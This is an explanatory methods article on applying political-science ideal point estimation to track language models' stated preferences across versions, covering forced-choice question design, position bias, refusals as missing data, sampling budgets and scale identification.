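# Estimating AI systems' latent preferences from forced choices across model versions

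## What is being estimated, and why raw agreement scores mislead

Ideal point estimation is a family of statistical methods for inferring where someone stands on a hidden scale, such as left to right, from their choices. Political scientists developed it to study votes in the US Congress and later applied it to courts, foreign legislatures, international bodies and surveys. The core idea, as Carroll (2023) explains in *Ideal Point Estimation*, is that a preference structure with few dimensions lies behind many separate choices. Researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

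Developers replace language models with new versions every few months, which raises the practical question of whether the model's preferences have changed. Suppose the old version agreed with 70 percent of the statements in a political questionnaire, and the new version agrees with 30 percent of the statements in a revised questionnaire. The model's preferences may have changed, or only the questions may have. The two percentages are not enough to tell which, and most of the techniques in ideal point estimation exist to address this problem.

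### Positions and cutpoints

An *actor* is whoever makes the choices, such as a member of a legislature. An *item* is one question with two permitted answers, here a roll call on which members vote Yea or Nay. A *session* is one round of data collection with its own items and actors, for instance a two-year Congress. The *latent scale* is the line on which the analyst places every actor. It is latent because only the votes can be observed. An actor's *ideal point* is the position on that line that the actor likes best.

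Each roll call sets two outcomes against each other, usually a bill and the status quo. If every member votes for the outcome nearer to their ideal point, all the members on one side of the midpoint between the outcomes vote Yea and all those on the other side vote Nay. A member exactly at this midpoint, called the *cutpoint*, would be indifferent. Poole's *NOMINATE*, a short history of the method, shows the result as rows of letters. With nine members ordered from left to right, one roll call might read YYYNNNNNN and the next NNNNNYYYY, which differ only in where the votes switch and in which direction.

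Votes that follow the strict rule exactly locate only the cutpoint. A bill at 0.4 set against a status quo at −1 has its cutpoint at −0.3, and so does a bill at 2.4 set against a status quo at −3, so both produce identical votes. Poole and Rosenthal (1983), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, note that, oddly, an analyst needs some voting errors to learn where the alternatives themselves lie. Real legislators make many errors. A *choice model* therefore replaces the strict rule with a probability of each answer, using a formula that varies by method. The analyst estimates the positions of the members and the roll calls together, using only the table of votes.

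These terms apply fairly directly to language models. Each *model version*, meaning one fixed set of weights served under stated settings, counts as a separate actor, much as two successive holders of one Senate seat do. An item might be a policy statement to accept or reject, and a session might be one questionnaire given to every version available in a given month.

### The same actor facing a different agenda

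Suppose an actor stays at 0, and each item is coded so that actors above its cutpoint answer yes and actors below it answer no. The first session has ten items, with cutpoints at −2.1, −1.7, −1.3, −1.0, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4. Seven of them are below 0, so the actor answers yes seven times. The second session has ten new items, with cutpoints at −1.2, −0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.4. Only three are below 0, so the actor's yes rate drops from 70 percent to 30 percent solely because the new items have different cutpoints.

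Three more actors facing the same two lists show how far percentages can stray from positions.

| Position in session 1 | Position in session 2 | Yes answers in session 1 | Yes answers in session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The actor who moved up the scale from 0 to 0.7 scores lower than before. The actor who moved to 1.2 scores the same as before, so anyone tracking the percentage would call it stable. The gap between the two actors who did not move grows from 20 points to 30, because more of the second session's cutpoints fall between them.

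Rates of agreement between two actors have the same defect. Without error, two actors disagree on exactly those items whose cutpoints lie between them, so the actors at 0 and 1 agree on eight items out of ten in the first session and seven in the second. Poole and Rosenthal credit a 1972 paper by Morrison with showing that the share of votes on which two legislators disagree measures neither a distance nor an angle. Likewise, if a new model version agrees with its predecessor on 80 percent of items, that figure depends partly on how the items were written. If both versions answered the same list, the disagreements are real, but their number is a poor guide to the size of the change, because a small change will look large when the list has many cutpoints between the two versions.

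Interest-group ratings of members of Congress have this problem too. Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group, picks a set of votes each year and rates every member by how often they took its side. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999), in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, observed that the chosen votes differ from year to year and between House and Senate, so the underlying scale can "shift and stretch". They converted each year's nominal ratings into a common unit, much as an inflation index does for consumer prices. On the adjusted scores, the average member of Congress moved strongly in the liberal direction between 1947 and 1994 and then back towards the conservative side. They also revisited two published studies and found that the choice between nominal and adjusted scores could greatly affect a researcher's conclusions. *Revisiting Adjusted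 ADA Scores for the U.S. Congress, 1947–2007* (2017) replicated the series and extended it to 2007.

Correcting the percentages is harder in practice than in the worked example, because a real analyst sees only the answers and not the cutpoints. A drop from seven yeses to three could mean that the actor stayed at 0 while the items shifted upwards, or that the actor fell to −1.2 while the items' cutpoints stayed the same. Both explanations fit the answers equally well, and more answers of the same kind will not distinguish them. The analyst has to hold something constant across the sessions, typically an item or an actor.

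Repeated questions are the plainest case. The United Nations General Assembly votes on some resolutions again and again, and *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?* finds that changes of position on them are common, with poor and aid-receiving states shifting serially on the same resolutions. It is hard to blame the agenda for that. (Where the agenda does change, Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, use information about its content to keep the estimates comparable over time.)

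In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The simulated user mentioned a randomly assigned political identity in passing, then asked about one of five topics, including abortion and climate change. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, xAI's assistant stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but continued to accommodate conservative ones. The scripts were constant, which removes the agenda problem, so the questions cannot explain the difference. Yet Timoneda reports that the average position stayed flat across the two releases, so an auditor who compared one overall score per release would have missed the change.

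### Placing actors and placing options

The data so far have come from many actors answering the same yes-or-no items, arranged in a table with a row for each actor and a column for each item. Analysts use such a table to estimate the actors' positions relative to one another. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built one from 1,221 congressional votes and the 1,327 members who cast them. They then asked 43 language models how they would vote on the same bills, allowing abstentions, and combined the two sets of votes. The models' positions are easy to interpret because they sit among legislators whose politics people already know. However, the table does not rank outcomes by how much a given model favours them.

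Researchers give a single actor many pairs of options and record which option it picks from each. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone showed how to turn such picks into a scale, using examples such as an observer repeatedly judging which of two handwriting specimens is better. His method depends on the observer's inconsistency. If specimen A beats B 99 times in 100 but beats C only 55 times, then A is far above B on the scale and only slightly above C. If the observer always made the same choice from each pair, the choices would give the order of the specimens but not the distances between them. Later writers call the scale values *utilities*, and options that the actor chooses more often have higher utilities.

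Comparing versions is no easier with this second kind of data. An option that wins most of its contests in one session may lose most of them in the next because stronger options have joined the list, which is the same moving agenda problem. Thurstone's scale also has no natural zero. He set one specimen as the origin and used the spread of judgements about it as the unit. Two model versions that each compare a set of policy outcomes therefore yield two lists of utilities, each with its own zero and unit, so 0.8 on one list need not match 0.8 on the other.

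The two kinds of estimate are easy to confuse. "Version B is to the right of version A" compares actors, while "Version B favours lower taxes over higher spending" compares options for one actor. A model of choice can join them by placing actors and options in a common space and assuming that an actor prefers whichever option lies closer to its ideal point. An ideal point in the middle of the scale makes sense only for some subjects. Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, explains that it is natural to suppose everybody wants more money rather than less, whereas with temperature or conservatism people tend to prefer some intermediate level and differ over which.

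These ideas developed over about sixty years. Thurstone's 1927 law placed options on a scale. At Harvard in 1948–49, the psychologist Clyde Coombs began work on the ideal point model and a technique he called unfolding, which recovers the common line from different people's rankings even when nobody knows the order of the options in advance. In 1982–83, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal built NOMINATE, a computer program that did something similar using only yea and nay votes, and they described it in a 1985 journal paper. By the end of the decade they had scaled the whole congressional roll-call record from 1789 to 1985. *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1990) reported that one major dimension predominated and that a second mattered at times.

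### Preference as a pattern of choices

These methods infer preferences from an actor's choices alone. A *preference*, in the behavioural sense, is a regular pattern in those choices, and it implies nothing about inner experience. Aldahoul and colleagues explicitly adopt this definition for language models. They say that a model's answers to repeated queries on political and normative questions form relatively stable patterns, and they use "ideology" as shorthand for those patterns, with no claim about beliefs or mental states. They point out that the study of legislators and judges has always worked this way. A senator's estimated position is the same whether she votes for a farm bill from conviction or because farmers elected her. Thurstone likewise let readers call the process behind a judgement psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, and he described the scale itself as "at best an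 artificial construct".

Defining preference by behaviour still involves claims that can be false. Thurstone later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that his unit was "frankly subjective" but that the method still provides formal checks of internal consistency. If an actor's choices fit no ordering, it has no preference to estimate in this sense. For language models, the first check is whether a model gives the same answer when it receives the same prompt twice. Aldahoul and colleagues used the least random sampling available and found high consistency, with a median above 0.95 on a standard agreement statistic. Shuffling the order of the permitted answers also made little difference, except for the smallest model they tested. These results are reassuring, but this is a weak test because it shows only that the pattern exists under one set of conditions.

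How much the pattern depends on those conditions is the main thing the definition leaves open. Human political views are at least somewhat robust to the wording of a question. A language model's answers vary heavily with wording, with the role a prompt assigns and with sampling settings, and for this reason Aldahoul and colleagues decline to speak of a single latent ideology per model. They describe a family of response patterns, one for each role and set of instructions, and call their own estimates "role-conditioned", because their prompts told the models to answer as a voter, a House member or a Supreme Court justice. (When they removed the role instructions, their conclusions broadly held.)

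Changing only the language of the questions can shift a model's score substantially. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models in English, French and Spanish on the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. GPT-3.5 scored 4.781 units higher on the economic axis in French than in English, and 4.179 units higher on the social axis. Across four repeated runs, no shift between languages had a standard deviation above 1.09 units, so run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain gaps that large. The shifts also had no common direction. Between English and Spanish, GPT-3.5 moved towards higher economic values and Mistral Large towards lower ones. A researcher who tested one version in English and its successor in French could mistake the change of language for a change of preference. The definition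 of the actor should therefore include the settings, and a position estimated under one language, role and prompt applies only to that combination until someone shows that it carries over to others.

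## Collecting forced choices from a language model

The settings are part of the actor, so a researcher has to fix them before collecting any answers. Researchers usually collect answers by *forced choice*, giving the model two options and requiring it to name one, normally with a single letter. The result has the same form as a roll-call vote, and a program can score it without interpreting any prose. But a model can return a letter that wasn't influenced by the content of the options, and much of the protocol exists to detect this.

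### From the question to the recorded letter

The first step is to write pairs of options, such as "the city spends its surplus on lower property taxes" and "the city spends its surplus on more frequent buses". The two options should match in length and framing, so that neither is chosen for reasons unrelated to policy. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) also require that no law or contract settles the matter and that whoever is choosing has the authority to decide, which rules out the answer "not my call".

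Loaded vocabulary is harder to control than length. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models the same policy questions in two vocabularies, using terms such as "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the terms alone reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for seven open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and in 4.2 percent for three closed ones. An item whose vocabulary changes between sessions should therefore count as a new item.

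The researcher then chooses the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), the reasoning mode and the client software. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) sent every question as a separate request with no memory or tools, at temperature 1. Only two models received a system prompt, which was a one-line format instruction. Aldahoul and colleagues chose the least random sampling, which makes answers easier to reproduce, but repeated draws then reveal little about whether the model would choose an option 60 or 95 percent of the time. The researcher should record what reasoning the model did as well as the reasoning mode requested. When Huang requested low-effort reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model did no reasoning on 96.5 percent of calls.

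The researcher then shows each pair in both orders, varies the labels and samples each prompt more than once. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this for sets of 50 items, such as jokes to compare for funniness. They gave seven open-weight models all 1,225 possible pairs from each set, in four wordings and both orders, with randomly drawn letters as labels, and sampled every combination several times. Random letters help separate a bias towards a letter from a bias towards a position, since a model that kept answering "B" when A always came first could be favouring either the letter or the second position.

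Yes-or-no questions can also distort the results, since a model may favour or avoid the word "yes" whatever the question. To separate the effects of wording and order, Huang asked both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" and switched the order of the printed answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the answer printed last, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Switching the order cancels only the second pull. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whether that meant approving or opposing the action, even when neutral letters stood for the answers. Items that name two courses of action avoid the pulls towards "no" and towards the affirmative, because neither option is a yes-or-no answer.

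Finally, a program reads the letter from each response. It should apply a strict rule, as Chawla and colleagues did when they discarded any output that did not match one of the two labels offered. Won and colleagues first used a looser parser that accepted an A or B found anywhere in the response. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of 40 draws, and the parser extracted a letter from each of those responses. Won and colleagues could correct the error because they had stored the raw text.

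The log should include that text, every refusal, the exact model identifier, the client version and the date. Automatic updates replaced the client program twice while Won and colleagues were collecting data. Chawla and colleagues used open weights partly because a provider can change a hosted model or its defaults. Sometimes the model's name stays the same after such a change, which is a problem for anchoring.

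### How averaging hides a position lock

Showing each pair of options in both orders is the standard remedy for a model that favours one position. This works well if the bias is mild, but if it is strong, averaging the two results hides which option the model prefers.

A short calculation shows why. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so even odds give 0. Suppose an option's content gives it log-odds of *s*, appearing first adds *b*, and appearing second subtracts *b*. The model then chooses the option with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s+b)) when it comes first and 1/(1 + e^−(s−b)) when it comes second. In the table, *s* stays at 1, a clear lean towards the option, while the order bias *b* increases.

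| Bias *b* | Probability when shown first | Probability when shown second | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.047 | 0.520 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

At *b* = 4 the mean probability is 0.52, which looks like near-indifference, although *s* alone implies 0.73. Averaging the log-odds instead solves this problem in principle. The log-odds are 5 and −3, so their mean is 1, which is *s*, and half their difference is 4, which is *b*.

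In practice, the log-odds have to be estimated from counts. With 20 draws in each order, this model has about a one-in-three chance of choosing the option all 20 times when it comes first and never when it comes second. Both log-odds are then infinite, and the usual correction, adding half a count to each total, gives *s* = 0 regardless of the true lean. *Position lock* means returning the same answer letter regardless of which option it labels. When the lock is complete, the answers contain no information about *s*.

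Huang fitted a curve of the same form to real models and found that position bias was largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly indifferent. When the model had a strong preference, both orders gave the same answer. With *s* = 8 and *b* = 4, for example, the probability of choosing the preferred option is above 0.999 in one order and about 0.98 in the other. A questionnaire full of easy questions will therefore show little position bias even if the model has a strong one.

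### Won, Jang and Kim's measurements

In July 2026 Won and colleagues tested nine models from five providers on 18 workplace and value dilemmas, such as candour against care. They asked in Korean and drew 40 single-letter answers per dilemma, 20 for each order of the two options. For each dilemma they computed *P*, the share of draws that chose a designated side, and they averaged 2 × |*P* − 0.5| over the 18 dilemmas to get a concentration index for each model. The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. Researchers commonly take a low value to mean that a model has no firm commitments.

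DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.06), Claude Opus 4.8 (0.34) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.48) scored low on the index. These three models also most often gave the same majority letter in both orders, on 18, 11 and 9 of the 18 dilemmas respectively. Across all nine models, the share of these locked dilemmas correlated with the index at −0.986.

Won and colleagues call that figure a structural consequence rather than a finding. A locked dilemma has a *P* near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index, so a model locked on 11 of 18 can score at most about 0.39. Some apparent locks also arise by chance. A model that chose either letter with equal probability on every draw would show the same majority letter in both orders on about six of the 18 dilemmas. Opus and DeepSeek clearly exceed that number. Sonnet does not, and Won and colleagues leave its case undetermined.

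Won and colleagues first queried the models through client programs, using a subscription command-line tool for Opus and an agent program with a small output budget for DeepSeek. They then got better evidence by querying the same models directly through the providers' programming interfaces (APIs).

| Model | Access path | Concentration index | Locked dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Subscription client | 0.34 | 11 of 18 |
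| Opus 4.8 | Direct API, reasoning off | 0.66 | 7 of 18 |
| Opus 4.8 | Direct API, reasoning enabled | 0.64 | 4 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Agent client, small budget | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Direct API, reasoning enabled | 0.63 | 4 of 18 |

For Opus, the whole rise in the index came when the client changed, and reasoning was off both before and after the change. Won and colleagues therefore don't credit reasoning for the rise, although they later blame the client for suppressing it. DeepSeek returned nothing through the API without a reasoning budget, so its two rows differ in both client and reasoning, and the contribution of each is unknown.

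They say that a low index can come from either a balanced model or a locked one, so anyone who reports the index should also report the share of locked dilemmas. An auditor who ignores that share could describe a model as neutral when it consistently takes sides under other settings. They do not present 0.64 as Opus's true commitment or say that a client changes a model's values.

Some comparisons between models are still informative despite position lock. If one model chooses a side well over half the time and another chooses it well under half the time, position lock cannot easily explain the difference, since a locked model sits near one half. Won and colleagues therefore counted only reversals in which both models were more than 0.1 from the midpoint. xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disagreed in this way on ten of the 18 dilemmas, and Grok 3 and Haiku on eight. Most disagreements within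 the Anthropic family disappeared under this rule, and the number of reversals between Opus and Sonnet fell from seven to two. DeepSeek had no reversals with any other model, but it was fully locked and so could not have had any. Haiku ranked above Opus on concentration under all three access conditions.

Changing clients between versions can create a false shift in estimated positions. A locked model is at even odds on every item, so it seems to sit at every cutpoint at once, and an estimation program will tend to place it near the middle. If a researcher tests its successor through a different client that doesn't cause the lock, the new version will appear to have moved outwards. For the same Opus model, *P* differed by an average of 0.31 between the subscription client and the API, and the model changed sides on four dilemmas.

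### Refusals are not random gaps

Opus declined to choose on 74 of 720 draws through the API and never through the subscription client. Some of these refusals came with the objection that a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. Refusals also depend on the topic and the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models survey questions preceded by a short biography of a simulated user. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 percent of the abortion prompts and 2.5 percent of those on Ukraine. Its first-attempt refusal rate was 25.5 percent for conservative users and 16.2 percent for liberal ones.

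A refusal is missing data, and the estimate depends on what the analyst assumes caused it. For example, a model might choose the first of two policies 24 times in 40 draws, choose the second 6 times and refuse 10 times.

| Treatment | Assumption | Estimated preference for the first policy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals | Refusing is unrelated to the choice | 0.80 |
| Code refusals as halfway | A refusal means indifference | 0.725 |
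| Model refusal separately | The model refuses 55 percent of the time when it leans to the second policy and 10 percent when it leans to the first | 0.67 |
| Report bounds | None | 0.60 to 0.85 |

Dropping refusals is the most common treatment, and it can remove whole questions or models as well as single responses. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a comparison of models with European survey respondents, excluded every question that at least one model refused completely, including one that asked respondents to place themselves on the left–right scale. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the items on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire. Such a cutoff could exclude a model under one prompt and admit it under another. On Swiss referendum questions, Gemini refused 98 percent of brief German prompts but only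 13 percent of those with full context.

The second treatment places refusals on the scale. Researchers who study legislatures have done this with abstentions. *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022), for example, describes a model by Rodríguez and Moser that puts non-response between a yes and a no. This placement suits a moderate legislator who cannot decide, but it is wrong for a language model that refuses because the topic is abortion.

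A researcher can instead include a third option in the question, but this changes how the model answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values in the abstract, and the models did so in 48 to 100 percent of comparisons. The researchers dropped those answers, ranked the values by the rest, and compared the ranking with one from forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also offered the neutral answers, and the researchers again dropped them, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below because too few decisive answers were left to support a ranking.

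Models can also choose the extra option for bad reasons. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to test questions that all had a correct answer, and one small model chose it on 86.5 percent of the questions in a science test. The option's position also affects how often models choose it, so it needs rotating like the first two. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), a Korean model picked "unknown" 92.6 percent of the time when it was listed first and about 95 percent of the time in other positions.

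Modelling refusal separately means estimating two linked equations, one for whether the model answers and one for what it answers. Rosas and Shomer did this for legislators who abstain. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) explains that, in surveys, such models often need a variable that affects whether people respond but not what they answer, and that the data may only weakly separate the two. The agent-style system prompt that Won and colleagues added to Opus did not meet this requirement. It reduced refusals from 85 to 0 in 720 draws, but it also moved the model's choices by an average of 0.17.

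Macmillan-Scott and colleagues show how much the treatment of missing answers can change a result on real data. They measured how much more liberal Claude Haiku 5.5's answers were for a liberal user than for a conservative one, on a five-point scale. The gap was 0.615 using all available answers, 0.579 using only questions answered for both users, and 0.551 with missing answers coded as neutral. Among answers the model gave only on a retry, which are the closest available to a sample of the missing ones, the gap was 0.472. Under the most extreme assumptions about the answers still missing, the gap could be as low as −0.045 or as high as 1.146. It is around half a point under every reasonable treatment and disappears only under an extreme assumption. A study that compares versions can easily report such a range, and should do so whenever the refusal rate differs between them.

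### More draws or more items

Won and colleagues divided 720 calls to a model into 40 draws for each of 18 dilemmas. More draws on a dilemma give a more precise estimate of the probability that the model chooses a given side, but they don't show how it would answer a different dilemma. At even odds, the standard error is 0.08 with 40 draws and would be 0.016 with 1,000.

In the first session of the earlier example, the actor at 0 answered yes to the item with its cutpoint at −0.2 and no to the one at 0.3, so its position lay between those values. If it answers without error, repeating the same ten items a million times would not narrow that interval, but adding an eleventh item with its cutpoint at 0.1 would.

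When choices include random error, repeated answers carry some information about an actor's distance from a cutpoint, since an actor close to it will answer inconsistently. But the peculiarities of an item's wording and subject affect every repeat in the same way, so an analyst who enters 40 repeats as 40 independent items will get a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of an average score into a part between questions and a part between draws on the same question. With *N* questions and *K* draws each, the variance of the average is (between-question variance + between-draw variance / *K*) / *N*. More draws shrink only the second term. Take a model that says yes half the time overall, with a between-question variance of 0.16 and a between-draw variance of 0.09. These are the standard errors of its yes rate over the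 whole pool of possible questions:

| Items | Draws per item | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40 | 720 | 0.095 |
| 18 | 400 | 7,200 | 0.094 |
| 72 | 10 | 720 | 0.048 |
| 360 | 2 | 720 | 0.024 |

Making ten times as many calls on the same 18 items barely reduces the error, while spreading the original number of calls over 360 items cuts it by three quarters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports similar results on other kinds of test. Differences between items accounted for about 80 percent of the variance on a general-knowledge test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget first for new items and then for new prompt wordings.

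The new items have to differ in substance. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) scored models on 100 mathematics problems built from templates. Problems from the same template share a structure but differ in their details. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.24 with ten templates and ten variants of each. Similarly, a hundred rewordings of ten political dilemmas give a much less precise estimate than a hundred distinct dilemmas. Huang applies this reasoning to his own study. He made 1.35 million calls but treats the dilemma as the unit of inference, so his sample size is at most 18.

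Some repetition is still necessary. A single draw cannot reveal a position lock, and even 20 draws in each order produce false alarms. Thurstonian utilities also depend on how often an option wins, so estimating them requires either repeated draws or many different opponents. A sensible way to divide the available draws is to give every item at least one in each order and repeat a subset of items often enough to estimate *b*.

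## Placing actors on a line from yes-or-no choices

Once the answers are in a table, the analyst can fit a choice model to them. The standard model assumes that actors prefer outcomes closer to their own position and that their choices include some random noise.

### From distances to a probability

Take an actor at position *x* who compares a yes outcome at *y* with a no outcome at *n*. Suppose that an outcome's utility falls with the square of its distance from the actor, so the yes outcome is worth −(*x* − *y*)² and the no outcome −(*x* − *n*)². The first minus the second is

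(*x* − *n*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 2(*y* − *n*)(*x* − *m*), where *m* = (*y* + *n*)/2.

The *x*² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line that crosses zero at the cutpoint, *m*.

Now add a random amount to each utility, to cover whatever the actor's position does not explain. The actor says yes if the total for yes is higher. If the difference between the two random amounts follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with fairly heavy tails) of scale *s*, then

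P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*x* − *m*))), where *β* = 2(*y* − *n*)/*s*.

The number *β* is the item's *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the answer changes as an actor's position passes the cutpoint. It is negative when the yes outcome lies to the left of the no outcome.

With *y* = 1, *n* = 0 and *s* = 1, the cutpoint is 0.5 and *β* is 2. An actor at 0 says yes with probability 0.27, an actor at 1 with probability 0.73 and an actor at 2 with probability 0.95. If the noise is four times as large, *β* drops to 0.5 and the probabilities for the actors at 0 and 1 become 0.44 and 0.56, so a single answer is very weak evidence of which of those two positions an actor holds.

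In *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) derive the model with normally distributed noise, which gives a curve of almost the same shape. They point out that it is equivalent to the two-parameter model used in educational testing, where *x* is a student's ability and the item is an exam question. Unlike test designers, who mostly want to know about the questions, political scientists nearly always want to know about the actors.

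The formula contains *m* and *β* but not *y* and *n* separately. Outcomes at 2 and −1 with noise of scale 3 give the same cutpoint (0.5) and discrimination (2) as outcomes at 1 and 0 with noise of scale 1, so both cases produce the same probabilities. An analyst can therefore infer where the outcomes lie from voting errors only by assuming something about the noise, for instance that it is equally large on every item. Placing the actors, however, requires only *m* and *β*.

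### Locating one actor

Suppose the analyst already knows that five items all have *β* = 2 and that their cutpoints are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An actor answers yes, yes, no, yes, no. No position fits this pattern perfectly, because the actor said no at 0 and yes at 0.5. For each possible position, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the five answers to get the *likelihood* of that position. This is valid if the noise on each item is independent of the noise on the others.

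| Position | Likelihood of the five answers |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0.076 |
| 0.3 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.002 |

The likelihood peaks at about 0.3, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the actor's position. It falls off slowly on either side, and the standard error is about 0.55, so five answers only narrow the position to between −0.8 and 1.4.

Because every item on this list has the same discrimination, any actor with three yeses gets the estimate 0.3, no matter which items they are. So when actors all answer the same equally discriminating items, raw percentages rank them correctly but still distort the distances between them. When discriminations differ, the estimate depends on the sum of *β* over the items the actor answered yes to, so a yes on an item with *β* = 4 counts as much as four yeses on items with *β* = 1.

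Items also differ in how much they narrow the estimate. An item's contribution to precision is *β*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the actor's probability of saying yes. With *β* = 2, this is 1 if the actor sits at the cutpoint, 0.42 if it is one unit away and 0.07 if it is two units away. Fifteen items with cutpoints two units from an actor add about as much precision as one item with its cutpoint at the actor's position. Kisaalita (2020) estimated legislators' positions from subsets of the congressional record and found that a small subset does not necessarily give inconsistent results, but that certain kinds of votes can shift the estimates substantially.

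### Fixing the origin, the unit and the direction

In practice the analyst has to estimate both the items' parameters and the actors' positions from the same table. The table does not determine which numbers to use for the scale. If every position *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, every cutpoint *m* becomes *am* + *b* and every discrimination *β* becomes *β*/*a*, then *β*(*x* − *m*) is unchanged, and so is every probability. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 50, for example, the actor at 1 moves to 60, the cutpoint at 0.5 moves to 55 and the discrimination falls from 2 to 0.2. The actor still says yes with probability 0.73. A negative *a* also swaps left and right.

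The analyst has to choose the line's origin, unit and direction. Clinton and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to fix the positions of two actors, for example Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal, at −1 and Senator Jesse Helms, a conservative, at +1. The other is to give all the positions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This doesn't set the direction, so the analyst must also choose which end is positive.

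A model with *d* dimensions needs *d*(*d* + 1) constraints, according to a result by Rivers (2003) that Clinton and colleagues cite. Of these, *d* set the origin, and the other *d*² rule out stretching, rotating and skewing the space in ways that changes to the item parameters could cancel out. One dimension therefore needs two constraints, and two dimensions need six, which an analyst can supply by fixing both coordinates of three actors.

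The choice of constraints is arbitrary, but it affects how people read the results. Suppose four model versions sit at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the analyst rescales them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The third version gets a score of 0.63. If a fifth version is added at 3 and the analyst rescales again, the third version's score becomes −0.07, even though its answers haven't changed. A score of zero on such a scale is the average of the actors in the table and has no connection with political neutrality.

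Fixing the positions of two actors avoids this problem, but the distance between them becomes the unit of the scale, so they need to be far apart. If an analyst fixes two successive versions of one model that answer almost identically, a few chance differences in their answers will stretch or shrink the whole scale.

### NOMINATE

Estimating actors and items together involves many unknowns. In one dimension, each actor has one unknown (its position) and each item has two. Clinton and colleagues count 1,168 unknowns for the 105th Senate, which had 100 members and 534 non-unanimous roll calls, and 75,485 for the House of Representatives from 1789 to 1985.

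NOMINATE estimates the items while holding the actors fixed, then estimates the actors while holding the items fixed, and repeats these steps until the positions barely change. In *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, Clinton and Jackman (2009) object that the procedure may stop, without warning, at something other than the best overall fit. They concede that they have little sense of how much this matters in practice.

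NOMINATE also uses a different utility function. In Voteview's *The NOMINATE Model*, utility follows a bell curve centred on the actor instead of a quadratic curve that keeps falling with distance. The two curves are nearly the same close to the actor, but the bell curve flattens out far away, so an extreme actor hardly distinguishes between two remote outcomes. The comparison below uses a yes outcome at 1 and a no outcome at 0, with the bell curve scaled so that the two models match at 0 and 1.

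| Actor's position | P(yes), squared distance | P(yes), bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Under squared distance, a no from the actor at 3 is very unlikely, so a single one pulls the actor's estimated position strongly towards the centre. NOMINATE uses the bell curve, under which that vote is not unusual, so its estimates are less sensitive to an extremist's occasional odd vote.

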